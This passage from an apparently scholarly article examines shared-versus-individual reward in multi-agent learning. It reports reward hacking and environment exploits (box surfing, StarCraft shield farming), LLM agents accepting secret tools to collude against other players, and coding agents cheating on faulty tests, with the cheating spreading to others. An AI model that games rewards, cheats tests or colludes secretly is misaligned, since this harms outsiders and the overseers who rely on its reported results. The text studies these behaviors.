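In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) also let each agent learn its own weights. Their method estimates how much an agent contributes to each team objective, much as COMA does for a single reward, and adjusts the weights according to how the resulting learning affects the team. It produced better trade-offs between objectives than the methods they compared it with, especially when agents could change their weights during an episode.

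### What happens when a partner turns selfish

These methods can all produce cooperation, but they select different kinds of it. The differences matter most when a partner stops cooperating.

| Method | Behavior it tends to select | What the behavior depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sharing above the threshold | Unconditional cooperation | The blend used in training |
| RUSP | Reciprocity, and coalitions when there isn't enough for everyone | What the agent remembers of others' behavior |
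| D3C | Mutual cooperation that can lapse | Shares that each agent keeps adjusting |
| Learned sharing with neighbors | Cooperation for the group's total | A common designer |
| LIO | Division of labor, or paid compliance | Payments that match how the recipient learns |
| Trading reward shares | Help for whoever sold the share | An agreed price and an enforceable contract |

Only RUSP's experiments tested whether a trained agent changes its behavior within an episode when its partner defects. D3C agents can also respond by changing their shares, but only with further training. If their designer froze the policies after a cooperative period, a new partner could exploit them.

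Compliance that depends on rewards from other agents has a similar weakness. In LIO, these rewards affect the recipient only through learning, and the recipient's policy does not take them as an input. While the recipient is still learning, the giver has to keep rewarding it for cleaning, or it will eventually learn that cleaning no longer benefits it. Once the recipient stops learning, it will go on cleaning whether or not the giver rewards it.

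## When sharing reward becomes collusion

In Clean Up, every agent that wants apples belongs to the group, so there are no outsiders to harm. In other settings, a blend can reward collusion, which is cooperation that raises the agents' reward but harms someone outside the group or undermines the purpose of the training. The earlier case of an agent that takes from an outsider to give to a teammate is an example.

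### Two firms that share profits

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. If they make Q units in total, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 − Q, so extra output lowers the price for both. Firm 1 makes q₁ units and earns a profit of q₁(12 − Q).

Under a blend, each firm maximizes its own profit plus λ times its rival's, where λ = τ/(2 − τ). This is h from Hamilton's rule for a team of two. Firm 1 stops gaining from extra output when

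12 − 2q₁ − (1 + λ)q₂ = 0

The firms are identical, so each makes 12/(3 + λ) units. The table also gives consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it equals Q²/2.

| Team spirit (τ) | λ | Total output | Price above cost | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 34.6 | 25.9 |
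| 0.67 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 35.3 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |

At τ = 1 the firms behave like a monopoly. They gain 4 and buyers lose 14. Nobody receives the other 10, which is the value of units the firms no longer make. The firms get most of their gain by τ = 2/3. Raising τ from there to 1 gains them only 0.7 more, while buyers lose another 5.5.

Suppose each firm can make either 3 or 4 units. If both make 4, each earns 16. If one makes 3 and the other makes 4, the first earns 15 and the second earns 20. If both make 3, each earns 18. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which making 3 units is the cooperative move. A researcher who recorded only the agents' rewards would count restricted output as a success.

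In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile only when τ exceeds 2/3. Firms that can choose any quantity have no such threshold. Starting from 4 units each, a firm that cuts its output by 0.1 loses 0.01 in profit and raises its rival's profit by 0.4. Any positive τ therefore makes some cut worthwhile.

Economists call λ a profit weight and use it to study common ownership, in which the same investors own shares in competing firms and so benefit from the profits of each. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) derives such weights from investors' financial stakes in each firm and their control over it.

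Sharing harms buyers here only because they are not in the group. If the blend counted consumer surplus as a third member's reward, output would rise with τ instead of falling. It would be 8 at τ = 0, 9.2 at τ = 2/3, and 12 at τ = 1, where price equals cost.

### Zero-sum rewards in OpenAI Five

Training OpenAI Five posed a similar problem between teams. Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, but both can collect gold, and the shaped reward function rewarded collecting gold. Two teams that left each other alone could both have earned more reward than two teams that fought.

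This is why they subtracted the enemy team's mean reward, written ē here, from each hero's. Hero i then receives

(1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ) − ē

According to dfarhi, making the ten rewards add up to zero was meant to prevent the two teams from finding outcomes that were good for both. The note doesn't report that the teams had ever found one.

Suppose each hero would collect 600 gold in a normal opening but 1,000 if both teams kept a truce. At 0.006 per unit of gold, the truce raises every hero's reward from 3.6 to 6. After the subtraction, both openings are worth 0, so neither team gains from keeping the truce. If either team breaks it and destroys an outermost tower, each of its heroes gains 2.25 and each enemy loses 2.25.

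The subtraction also gives heroes a reason to defend. Without it, losing a tower would not directly lower their reward, since the reward table covers destroying towers but not losing them.

Blending doesn't change a team's mean, so the subtraction rules out deals between teams at every τ, but it doesn't rule out deals between individual heroes on opposite sides. Suppose two opposing heroes avoid each other, and each uses the time to collect 100 gold that a teammate would otherwise have collected. Neither team's mean changes. Each of the two heroes gains 0.6(1 − τ), and each of the two teammates loses as much. The gain shrinks from 0.6 at τ = 0 to zero at τ = 1, so a higher team spirit weakens the incentive for this kind of collusion.

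The formula includes only the ten heroes. Whether subtracting opponents' reward benefits outsiders depends on how the designer divides the teams. If the two firms were opponents and each maximized its profit minus its rival's, λ would be −1. Each would produce 6 units, the price would fall to the cost, and consumer surplus would rise to 72. If the firms were teammates competing against another pair, subtracting the other pair's profit would not change their incentive to help each other.

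The subtraction also removes cooperation that harms nobody. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be worth 0, while a lone defector would get 6. The subtraction suits games like Dota 2, where the designers want the two sides to share no interests.

### An adversary that favored one agent

In another system, the designers allied two learners on purpose. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, a method that generates its own training tasks. It trains three learners together:

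- The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to train.
- The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same tasks.
- The adversary creates the tasks, for example by placing the walls of a maze.

In PAIRED, the adversary and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist receives the negative of this gap. An adversary rewarded only when the protagonist fails could build mazes with no way through. PAIRED's adversary would get no reward for such mazes, because both agents would score zero. It gets the most reward from tasks that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't solve yet.

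The alliance seems to have helped in mazes. Dennis and colleagues tried two variants with no fixed antagonist, so the adversary had no lasting partner. Protagonists trained this way solved simpler mazes and did worse in unfamiliar ones, although they still beat agents trained on random mazes. The variants also calculated the gap differently, so the loss of the alliance may not fully explain these results.

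The adversary finishes building a maze before either agent moves, and both agents get the same maze. The researchers also tried PAIRED on a robotics task in which the adversary applied physical forces during the episode. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, reports that training did not work. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.

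PAIRED relies on the gap between the antagonist's and the protagonist's scores. An adversary that treats the two agents differently makes this gap misleading. Suppose two equally skilled agents each score 100 when left alone and 20 under strong forces. The gap is 0 if the adversary treats them alike, but 80 if it disturbs only the protagonist, even though the protagonist has nothing to learn from the antagonist.

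Dharna and colleagues did not establish how the adversary told the two agents apart. They suggest that the agents may have begun to visit different states, such as different positions or speeds, which would have let the adversary infer which one it was facing. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize, which would make both partners colluders, but this is conjecture. The reported behavior requires only that the adversary learned to favor one agent.

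The account gives no measurements of the forces, and the original paper reports a success on a similar task, in which the adversary added torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every step. Agents trained with PAIRED coped better with unfamiliar mass and friction than agents trained against an adversary that only tried to lower their score. Dharna and colleagues don't explain how the failed experiments differed from this one.

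It is also unclear how much rewarding the antagonist with the gap mattered. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes a version of PAIRED in which both agents learn from their own scores and only the adversary receives the gap. Dennis and colleagues had found that agents trained this way learned more complex behavior, probably because the gap also depends on the other agent's performance, which makes it a noisy signal. But the antagonist would still score higher on an easy task, and the adversary would still gain by giving it one. A more direct remedy would be to make the adversary choose its forces before the episode and apply the same ones to both agents.

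### Pricing algorithms that learn from their own profit

Firms can restrict output without sharing any profit if they compete repeatedly. Suppose both firms from the earlier example make 3 units, and each will switch to 4 for good if the other ever makes more than 3. Each earns 18 per period. A firm that breaks the arrangement does best by making 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25 once and 16 in every later period. It gains 2.25 immediately and then loses 2 per period. If it values profit next period at more than 53% of the same profit now, it does better by continuing to make 3.

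*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would reach such an arrangement by themselves. The simulated firms set prices rather than quantities. Each algorithm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of each price's value after each combination of recent prices and updates one entry at a time. The algorithms could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profit, so τ was 0.

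Prices consistently settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. Adding competitors weakened the effect, but it remained substantial with three or four firms. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both prices then gradually recovered. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

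One objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly to matter. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learning takes about a million steps. If prices changed once an hour, as the paper reports for a real market, this would take over a century. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge choosing algorithms that learn slowly, but say that prices start to rise much earlier.

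*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research finding that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits collusion between the programs, but firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the research doesn't show what the programs had learned or what reward they had learned from.

A more serious objection is that the apparent punishment may not be a punishment for cutting prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of similar algorithms and then switched learning off. They reproduced both the high prices and the price drop and recovery that follow a forced price cut. But a forced price *increase* usually set off the same drop and recovery. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices ended up in the same pattern from every possible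 starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

The algorithms also failed to cooperate with an opponent that actually punished undercutting. The opponent started at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if undercut. Of the 2,048 trained algorithms, 77% undercut it within four periods.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated whether cheating would have been profitable. A price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues' explanation predicts. But the best long-term plan against the partner's fixed behavior would have raised an algorithm's profit by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the algorithms had stopped experimenting before they found these more profitable plans, not because of the threat of punishment. In five pairs trained until their behavior was stable, as in the original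 study, the average gain was still 10.4%.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms from different pairs, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they rematched their algorithms, although prices partly recovered when the new pairs kept learning.

Calvano and colleagues say that high prices alone don't prove collusion, which for economists requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. Buyers pay the same whatever causes the high prices, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the algorithms have merely failed to learn, better learning could lower prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted algorithms reached competitive prices once they also learned from what other prices would have earned.

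### Language models offered secret tools

Language models can also collude without a shared reward or any training in the game. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models a secret advantage in two four-player games. One was Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff about the cards they put down and the next player can challenge them. The other was a text version of Cleanup. Each player had its own score and no share in anyone else's.

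A model could accept or refuse a tool, which was either a private channel to one other player or a hint that only the two of them would see. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. If the model accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hint, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer kept the private access but no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Four newer models also accepted under the neutral wording.

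Accepting a hint did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation. Only 3% of the hints offered to GPT-4.1 led to an active tool.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players with the private channel challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning, and their scores levelled off while the allies kept earning.

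The models' behavior with the channel is better evidence of collusion than their behavior with the hint. In Liar's Bar, the hint was to challenge the other players and not one's partner, so a model that did this was following advice. The models worked out their own agreements over the channel, although the experimenters had provided it and suggested an alliance.

Telling the models to maximize their scores accounts for some of the acceptances. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14% of the time, but it still always accepted the channel, and the eight open models behaved as before. The experiments show that models will collude for individual gain when someone offers them the chance. Because the experiments involved no training, they don't show whether a shared reward would have made the models more likely to collude.

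### What blending adds to repeated interaction

Repeated interaction can keep prices high when agents can react to each other's past behavior and care enough about the future. It can also keep them high by accident, if agents stop exploring too early. Blending individual and team reward gives agents a reason to restrict output even if they meet only once and understand the game perfectly. Better learning would not remove that reason, and might help agents restrict output sooner.

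Sharing reward has little effect on how patient the firms must be to sustain a collusive arrangement. In the repeated duopoly, each firm must value next period's reward at more than 53% of this period's when τ is 0, and at more than 51% when τ is 2/3. Sharing makes it less tempting to break the arrangement, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking it, because firms that share profits hold back some output even after the arrangement collapses. Blending therefore mainly affects what agents do without any arrangement.

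Agents that learn restraint from a blended reward may also keep it when their partner changes. The pricing algorithms lost most of their high prices when they met strangers, because their behavior fitted one partner. But a firm trained at τ = 2/3 to make 3.4 units would still make 3.4 against a new rival if its policy did not depend on its rival. A selfish rival's best response is to make 4.3, for a total of 7.7 instead of the 8 that two selfish firms would make. Buyers would still be slightly worse off, and the selfish firm would earn 18.4 while the other earned 14.7.

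These are predictions from a simple model. The pricing and language-model experiments did not vary τ, and the account of PAIRED doesn't compare the failed task with and without a shared interest. A direct test would train pricing algorithms at several values of τ, with and without a memory of past prices, and measure both consumer surplus and profit. Algorithms without memory cannot punish each other, so if their prices rose with τ and stayed high after rematching, the blend would be the likely cause. The test should also let the algorithms learn from the prices they didn't choose. Otherwise, prices might be high at τ = 0 because the algorithms had not finished learning.

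## How teams come to exploit flaws in the environment

Agents can also raise their reward by exploiting a mistake in the training setup. Some well-known exploits come from teams that shared all their reward. Sharing may have helped cause them, but in most of these cases a single agent could have profited from the same mistake.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of a badly written reward from exploits of a badly built environment. One of their examples of a bad reward is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on those points found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. It scored 20% more than human players on average. Similarly, a bonus for working in parallel can lead a language model to fake parallel work by starting helper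 agents that contribute nothing.

In an environment exploit, the reward may describe the goal correctly, but the simulator allows a way of reaching it that the designers never intended. One way to distinguish this from a flawed reward is to imagine rewarding only the real goal. If the boat earned reward only for winning, circling in the lagoon would earn it nothing. An environment exploit would still earn reward, because the agents win by the simulator's rules.

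The distinction between environment flaws and reward flaws isn't always sharp. The boat's trick required both a reward for hitting targets and targets that reappeared. Dharna and colleagues classify one StarCraft exploit as an environment flaw partly because the designers changed the simulator. If the designers had added a penalty instead, the exploit would have counted as a reward flaw.

Changing τ fixes neither kind of flaw because it only redistributes the existing reward. That reward can differ from the real goal even at τ = 1. For example, the altered OpenAI Five agent won more games without earning more shaped reward.

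### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward for hiding or seeking.

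After that, every hider receives +1 per step if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents receive no reward for using boxes or ramps, and no individual reward for staying hidden or finding a hider.

This reward is stricter than a team mean. Suppose each hider individually received +1 when hidden and −1 when seen. If a seeker saw one of three hiders, the mean would be 1/3, but all three actually receive −1. Each hider therefore has a strong reason to help hide the others.

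As the teams trained against each other, their strategies developed in six stages:

| Stage | New behavior | Total episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Start of training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
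| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | After stage 5 |

The counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132 million episodes to reach stage 4, the stage they had expected to be the last.

Stage 5, known as box surfing, depends on a flaw in how agents move. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent was not on the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box and move both of them by pushing itself. The seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter.

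The hiders exploited flaws too. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of the world had no boundary, and hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Because they had a head start, they always won. OpenAI's captions, as Packt Hub reproduced them, describe hiders running off with a box "in rare cases", so the two accounts may refer to different versions.

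The designers responded by putting walls around the play area and adding a penalty of −10 for agents that left an 18-meter square. A single deduction of 10 would hardly have discouraged an escape that could raise a hider's total from −144 to +144. Without the walls, the penalty would have to apply at every step, or at least many times, to be effective.

Even after this fix, hiders found that they could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. Packt Hub also reports that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI said that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

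### What the hide-and-seek teams added

Teamwork helped the hiders defend against box surfing. They often divided the work by each bringing a different box, and teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider did. Per hider, though, teams of three locked less than half as many boxes as a hider working alone, possibly because the boxes ran out, the hiders got in each other's way, or some of them did little. One or two hiders often didn't have enough time to lock every box.

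When Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker, the agents still went through all six stages, including box surfing. With one agent on each side, individual and team reward are the same, so τ has no effect. Competition and the flaw in the environment were therefore enough to produce box surfing without shared reward.

In a world without walls, single hiders learned to run away while using boxes as movable shields, and the agents got no further than the second stage. When team sizes varied from one to three, the agents reached the fourth stage. This may be because a moving shield easily hides one agent, while the team reward requires hiding all of them. But the larger games also had more seekers, and the experiment tested how much variety the agents needed in training, so it provides little evidence about the reward's effect.

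### A replication with pretrained agents

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (October 2026) repeated a version of the game with a pretrained model, so the agents started with general knowledge. The model controlled one hider and one seeker. The hider prepared the scene, then handed control to the seeker. The agents saw only generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every five games, the hider and seeker each reviewed what had happened and wrote down lessons for the next round.

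Hiders built a shelter by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after at most 50. The original agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes, respectively.

Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct ratio of learning efficiency. The original agents started with random networks and had to discover what a ramp could do, whereas the new ones already knew and mainly had to learn how to use one in this world. The new agents' task was harder in another respect, because they had to work out the positions of visible objects from images, while the original agents received those positions directly.

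Chi and colleagues highlight only ordinary uses of panels and ramps, and nothing like box surfing. The agents played few games, so this is weak evidence that pretrained agents avoid exploits. General knowledge helps an agent use a ramp as intended, but the agent would still have to discover a flaw in this particular simulator, or guess that one exists. The replication had only one agent on each side, so it provides no evidence about sharing reward.

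### Two exploits in StarCraft

In 2026, Dharna and colleagues published accounts of two exploits by teams of StarCraft agents, each from a researcher who had worked on the project. Both happened during work on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets the goal as winning as often as possible, but its default reward also includes damage and kills, and every agent on the team receives the same reward. *FCMNet* (2022) describes that reward as the damage dealt, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning.

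Some enemy units have shields that agents have to shoot away before they can reduce the units' health. A shield grows back if the unit takes no damage for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan says that the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover, and then damage them again.

If a shield was worth 50 points and the amounts above applied at the time, shooting it away four times would have earned as much as winning the battle. The agents could collect both rewards if they won before time ran out. Otherwise the battle counted as a defeat, so their reward could rise while their win rate fell.

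Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched this exploit, but don't say how. *SMAClite* (2023) still describes the SMAC reward as including shield points removed from enemies, so the patch apparently did not exclude shields. Subtracting points whenever a shield regrows is one possible fix, because a full cycle of depletion and regrowth would then earn nothing.

Jakob Foerster recounts the other exploit, which appeared in the first experiments without shaped rewards. The agents learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought well enough to raise the team's reward. The researchers initially thought the reward was rising because the agents were learning to fight. In the published version of SMAC, the unshaped reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, again shared by the whole team.

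An unshaped reward gives agents no reason to farm shields, but it did not remove this flaw, because handing control to the built-in AI helped them win. The designers fixed the flaw by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. The published benchmark also turns off the automatic attacks that idle units normally make when an enemy approaches or attacks them. Samvelyan and colleagues say they did this to limit the built-in AI's influence on the agents, but they do not connect it to the exploit.

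Both accounts show that fully shared reward doesn't prevent exploits, but neither compares it with individual rewards, so they don't show that it makes exploits more common.

### Who profits from an exploit

How τ affects an exploit depends on who gains from it. Suppose an exploit changes an agent's own reward by g and its teammates' rewards by a total of B. It raises the agent's blended reward when

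g + hB > 0

where h is again the weight on one teammate's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own. For a team of five:

| Change for the agent (g) | Total change for teammates (B) | The exploit pays when |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +40 | τ has any value |
| +10 | −16 | τ is below 0.89 |
| −3 | +12 | τ is above 0.63 |

Box surfing and leaving the controlled area probably belong in the first row. A seeker that surfs into a shelter gets to see a hider, and a StarCraft unit under better control is more useful to itself and its team, so raising τ would not remove either incentive. Raising τ would remove the incentive for exploits that take reward from teammates (second row) and create one for exploits that require a sacrifice (third row).

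Farming shields is more complicated because a shield is a shared resource that regrows, like the apples in Commons Harvest. Suppose each of five agents received reward for its own damage and kills, and any of them could earn 20 by finishing off a nearly defeated enemy. If they all hold their fire, the shield will regrow and they can shoot it away for 10 each before time runs out. A selfish agent takes the 20, but with blending, finishing off the enemy is worth only 20 − 16τ to the agent that does it, so waiting is better when τ exceeds 0.625.

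Sharing reward taught agents in Commons Harvest to let apples regrow, and it could teach a StarCraft team to let enemy shields regrow in the same way. The designers want only the first behavior, but the reward doesn't distinguish between them. However, if each agent fights a separate enemy, it can repeatedly collect reward from that enemy's regrowing shield without needing its teammates to hold back. Samvelyan's account doesn't specify whether the agents held back as a team or exploited the shields individually.

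### Exploits that need several agents

Baker and colleagues describe a related game in which an unexpected strategy did require teamwork. Three hiders had to protect food from two seekers, and every piece the seekers collected lowered each hider's reward by 3. During the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes, instead of building a large fort around the food as the designers expected. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box for the trap without blocking the others' way out.

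Whether this counts as an exploit is debatable, since no rule prohibited pushing the seekers, but it shows why joint exploits are harder to find. If three agents each have to do something they would do by chance in 1% of games, and their choices are independent, all three will do it in only one game in a million.

Changing τ would affect what the agents learn from the rare success, but would not improve its initial odds. Under full sharing, all three agents receive the reward, so training makes each agent's part more likely. With individual rewards, training would not reinforce the actions of an agent that helped but received no reward. Sharing may delay the discovery of exploits that one agent can carry out alone, because teammates' rewards add noise to the signal.

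### Who would stop an exploit

When agents share all reward equally (τ = 1), every agent gains from an exploit that raises the team's reward, so no teammate has a reason to interfere. When each agent receives only its own reward (τ = 0), a teammate has a reason to interfere if the exploit lowers that teammate's reward, or if the teammate can earn more by interfering. The reward gives agents no reason to protect the designers' purpose in either case.

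Opponents can have more reason than teammates to stop an exploit. In hide-and-seek, the hiders responded to box surfing by locking the boxes, because the seekers' gain was their loss. SMAC's enemy units followed a fixed script, so they could not learn to stop agents from repeatedly damaging their regenerating shields for reward. Still, competition is an unreliable safeguard. Seekers could not counter hiders that ran away forever, and in PAIRED the adversary had an incentive to help one of the agents it was supposed to test.

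Some language models refuse to exploit a flaw even when doing so would help them pass a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

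Most of the other models Vaid tested were much more likely to cheat after seeing such an example. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a warning from an honest teammate helped, but its effect depended on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labeled the cheat in the example, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

### Cheating that spreads without shared reward

Vaid's experiments also show how easily a difference in instructions can look like an effect of teamwork. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

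After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing an exploit work was enough to prompt this, without further training. Vaid did not vary how agents shared reward.

An agent that learned an exploit alone can also pass it to others. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained individual models to write code for a testing program that could be tricked into reporting a pass, then showed that code to other models as examples. After seeing ten submissions from one trained model, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a trick in 76.5% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. A team can therefore pick up an exploit even if its members share no reward, though some models do so much more readily than others.

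### No experiment has varied τ and counted exploits

No published experiment appears to vary τ and count how often agents exploit flaws. Studies that count exploits have varied other things. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), exploits were 31% less common when the reward closely matched the real goal than when it matched poorly, and 19% less common with frequent rewards than with sparse ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing weaknesses in the environment reduced the rate of exploits by language models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. These results suggest that flaws matter a great deal, but they don't rule out an effect of sharing reward.

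The nearest comparison comes from economics. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) describes an experiment in which teams of a manager and a contestant were liable for cheating either individually or jointly. Under joint liability, it was less common for only the manager to cheat and more common for only the contestant to cheat. The analogy is loose because team members shared liability rather than reward, but it suggests that researchers should record who carries out an exploit as well as how often it happens.

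A direct test could use the StarCraft battles with the shield flaw left in. Researchers would give each agent an individual reward for the damage it deals, train teams at several values of τ, and count how often the teams let a shield regrow and then shoot it down again. If the comparison with Commons Harvest is right, this farming should become more common as τ rises when several agents attack the same enemy, but not when each agent fights a different one.

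The test should compare teams at equal levels of skill as well as after equal amounts of training. Box surfing took 380 million episodes to appear, so a value of τ that only slowed learning could appear to prevent exploits. A separate set of battles that keeps the boundary flaw would be a useful control, because handing units to the built-in AI benefits the whole team. τ should therefore affect how soon agents discover that exploit, but not whether it increases their reward.

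## Blended rewards for teams of language models

Teams of language models cooperate by writing messages. One model might write a program while another writes tests for it. Each follows a prompt that describes its role and reads what the other wrote before its next turn. An automatic check then scores the final program or answer, and training has to turn that one score into a signal for every message.

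Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has a model answer the same prompt several times and scores each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

The simplest way to extend GRPO to a team is to run the whole conversation several times and give every message in a run the same advantage. If two of four runs solve the problem, every message in those two gets +1, including the useless ones, and every message in the other two gets −1. This is full sharing (τ = 1), so the training signal is noisy.

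### A team reward plus a local reward

Running whole conversations also makes the comparison unfair. The runs diverge after the first message, so the second agent answers a different prompt in each run and may score above average only because the first agent's message was good.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, avoid this by branching inside a single conversation. At each turn, an agent writes four candidate messages for the same prompt. The training program scores all four, computes their advantages within that group, and continues the conversation from the best one. Agent i's reward is

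r_i = α·(team reward) + (agent i's local reward)

In a coding team, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. That same pass rate makes up 80% of the coder's local reward, and the rest comes from checking whether the program runs. The tester's local reward depends largely on whether a correct reference program passes the tester's tests.

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1, nominally an equal blend, and did not tune it. The choice of α affects training less than one would expect from the formula. If all four of the coder's candidates run, both of its rewards rise and fall with the same pass rate, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages at every α.

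The tester's four candidates can't change the program until the coder revises it, so they all get the same pass rate, and subtracting the group's average removes the team reward. The tester therefore gets no credit for exposing a bug that the coder fixes on its next turn. Its local reward could favor tests so easy that any program passes them, although the published reward also includes a term for catching planted errors.

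Which messages were compared made a large difference. The table shows success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and in Plan-Path the model must find a route across a grid. The last two columns show results on benchmarks of contest problems in programming and mathematics.

| Training | Sokoban | Plan-Path | CodeContests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, GRPO | 14% | 47% | 12% | 18% |
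| Team, no training | 16% | 71% | 18% | 37% |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 30% | 96% | 10% | 33% |
| Team, branching at each turn, one model per role | 98% | 96% | 18% | 57% |

In both contest columns, the team performed worse with ordinary GRPO than with no training. The single model is a weak baseline for the two puzzles because only the team has a member that writes and runs code.

The agents also had to train together. In Plan-Path with a smaller model, two agents trained separately solved 16% of problems as a team, while two trained together solved 96%. One of the jointly trained agents had learned to write search algorithms, and the other had learned to check their output and correct the route. Neither could do the other's job, since success fell to 6% when Zhao and colleagues swapped the models between roles.

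Another test replaced the detailed rewards with a reward of 1 for solving the task and 1 for a correctly formatted message. Success fell only from 96% to 93% in Sokoban and from 93% to 89% in Plan-Path, so the agents could learn these puzzles without the detailed rewards. But the format check is still a local reward, so even this test doesn't show what a purely shared reward would do.

### Individual correctness or correct consensus

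Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, did vary a weight. Four small language models answered a multiple-choice science question one after another, and each could read the earlier agents' answers and reasoning. The reward mixed two scores:

- Individual correctness is the fraction of the four agents that answer correctly.
- Correct consensus is the fraction that gives the most common answer if that answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

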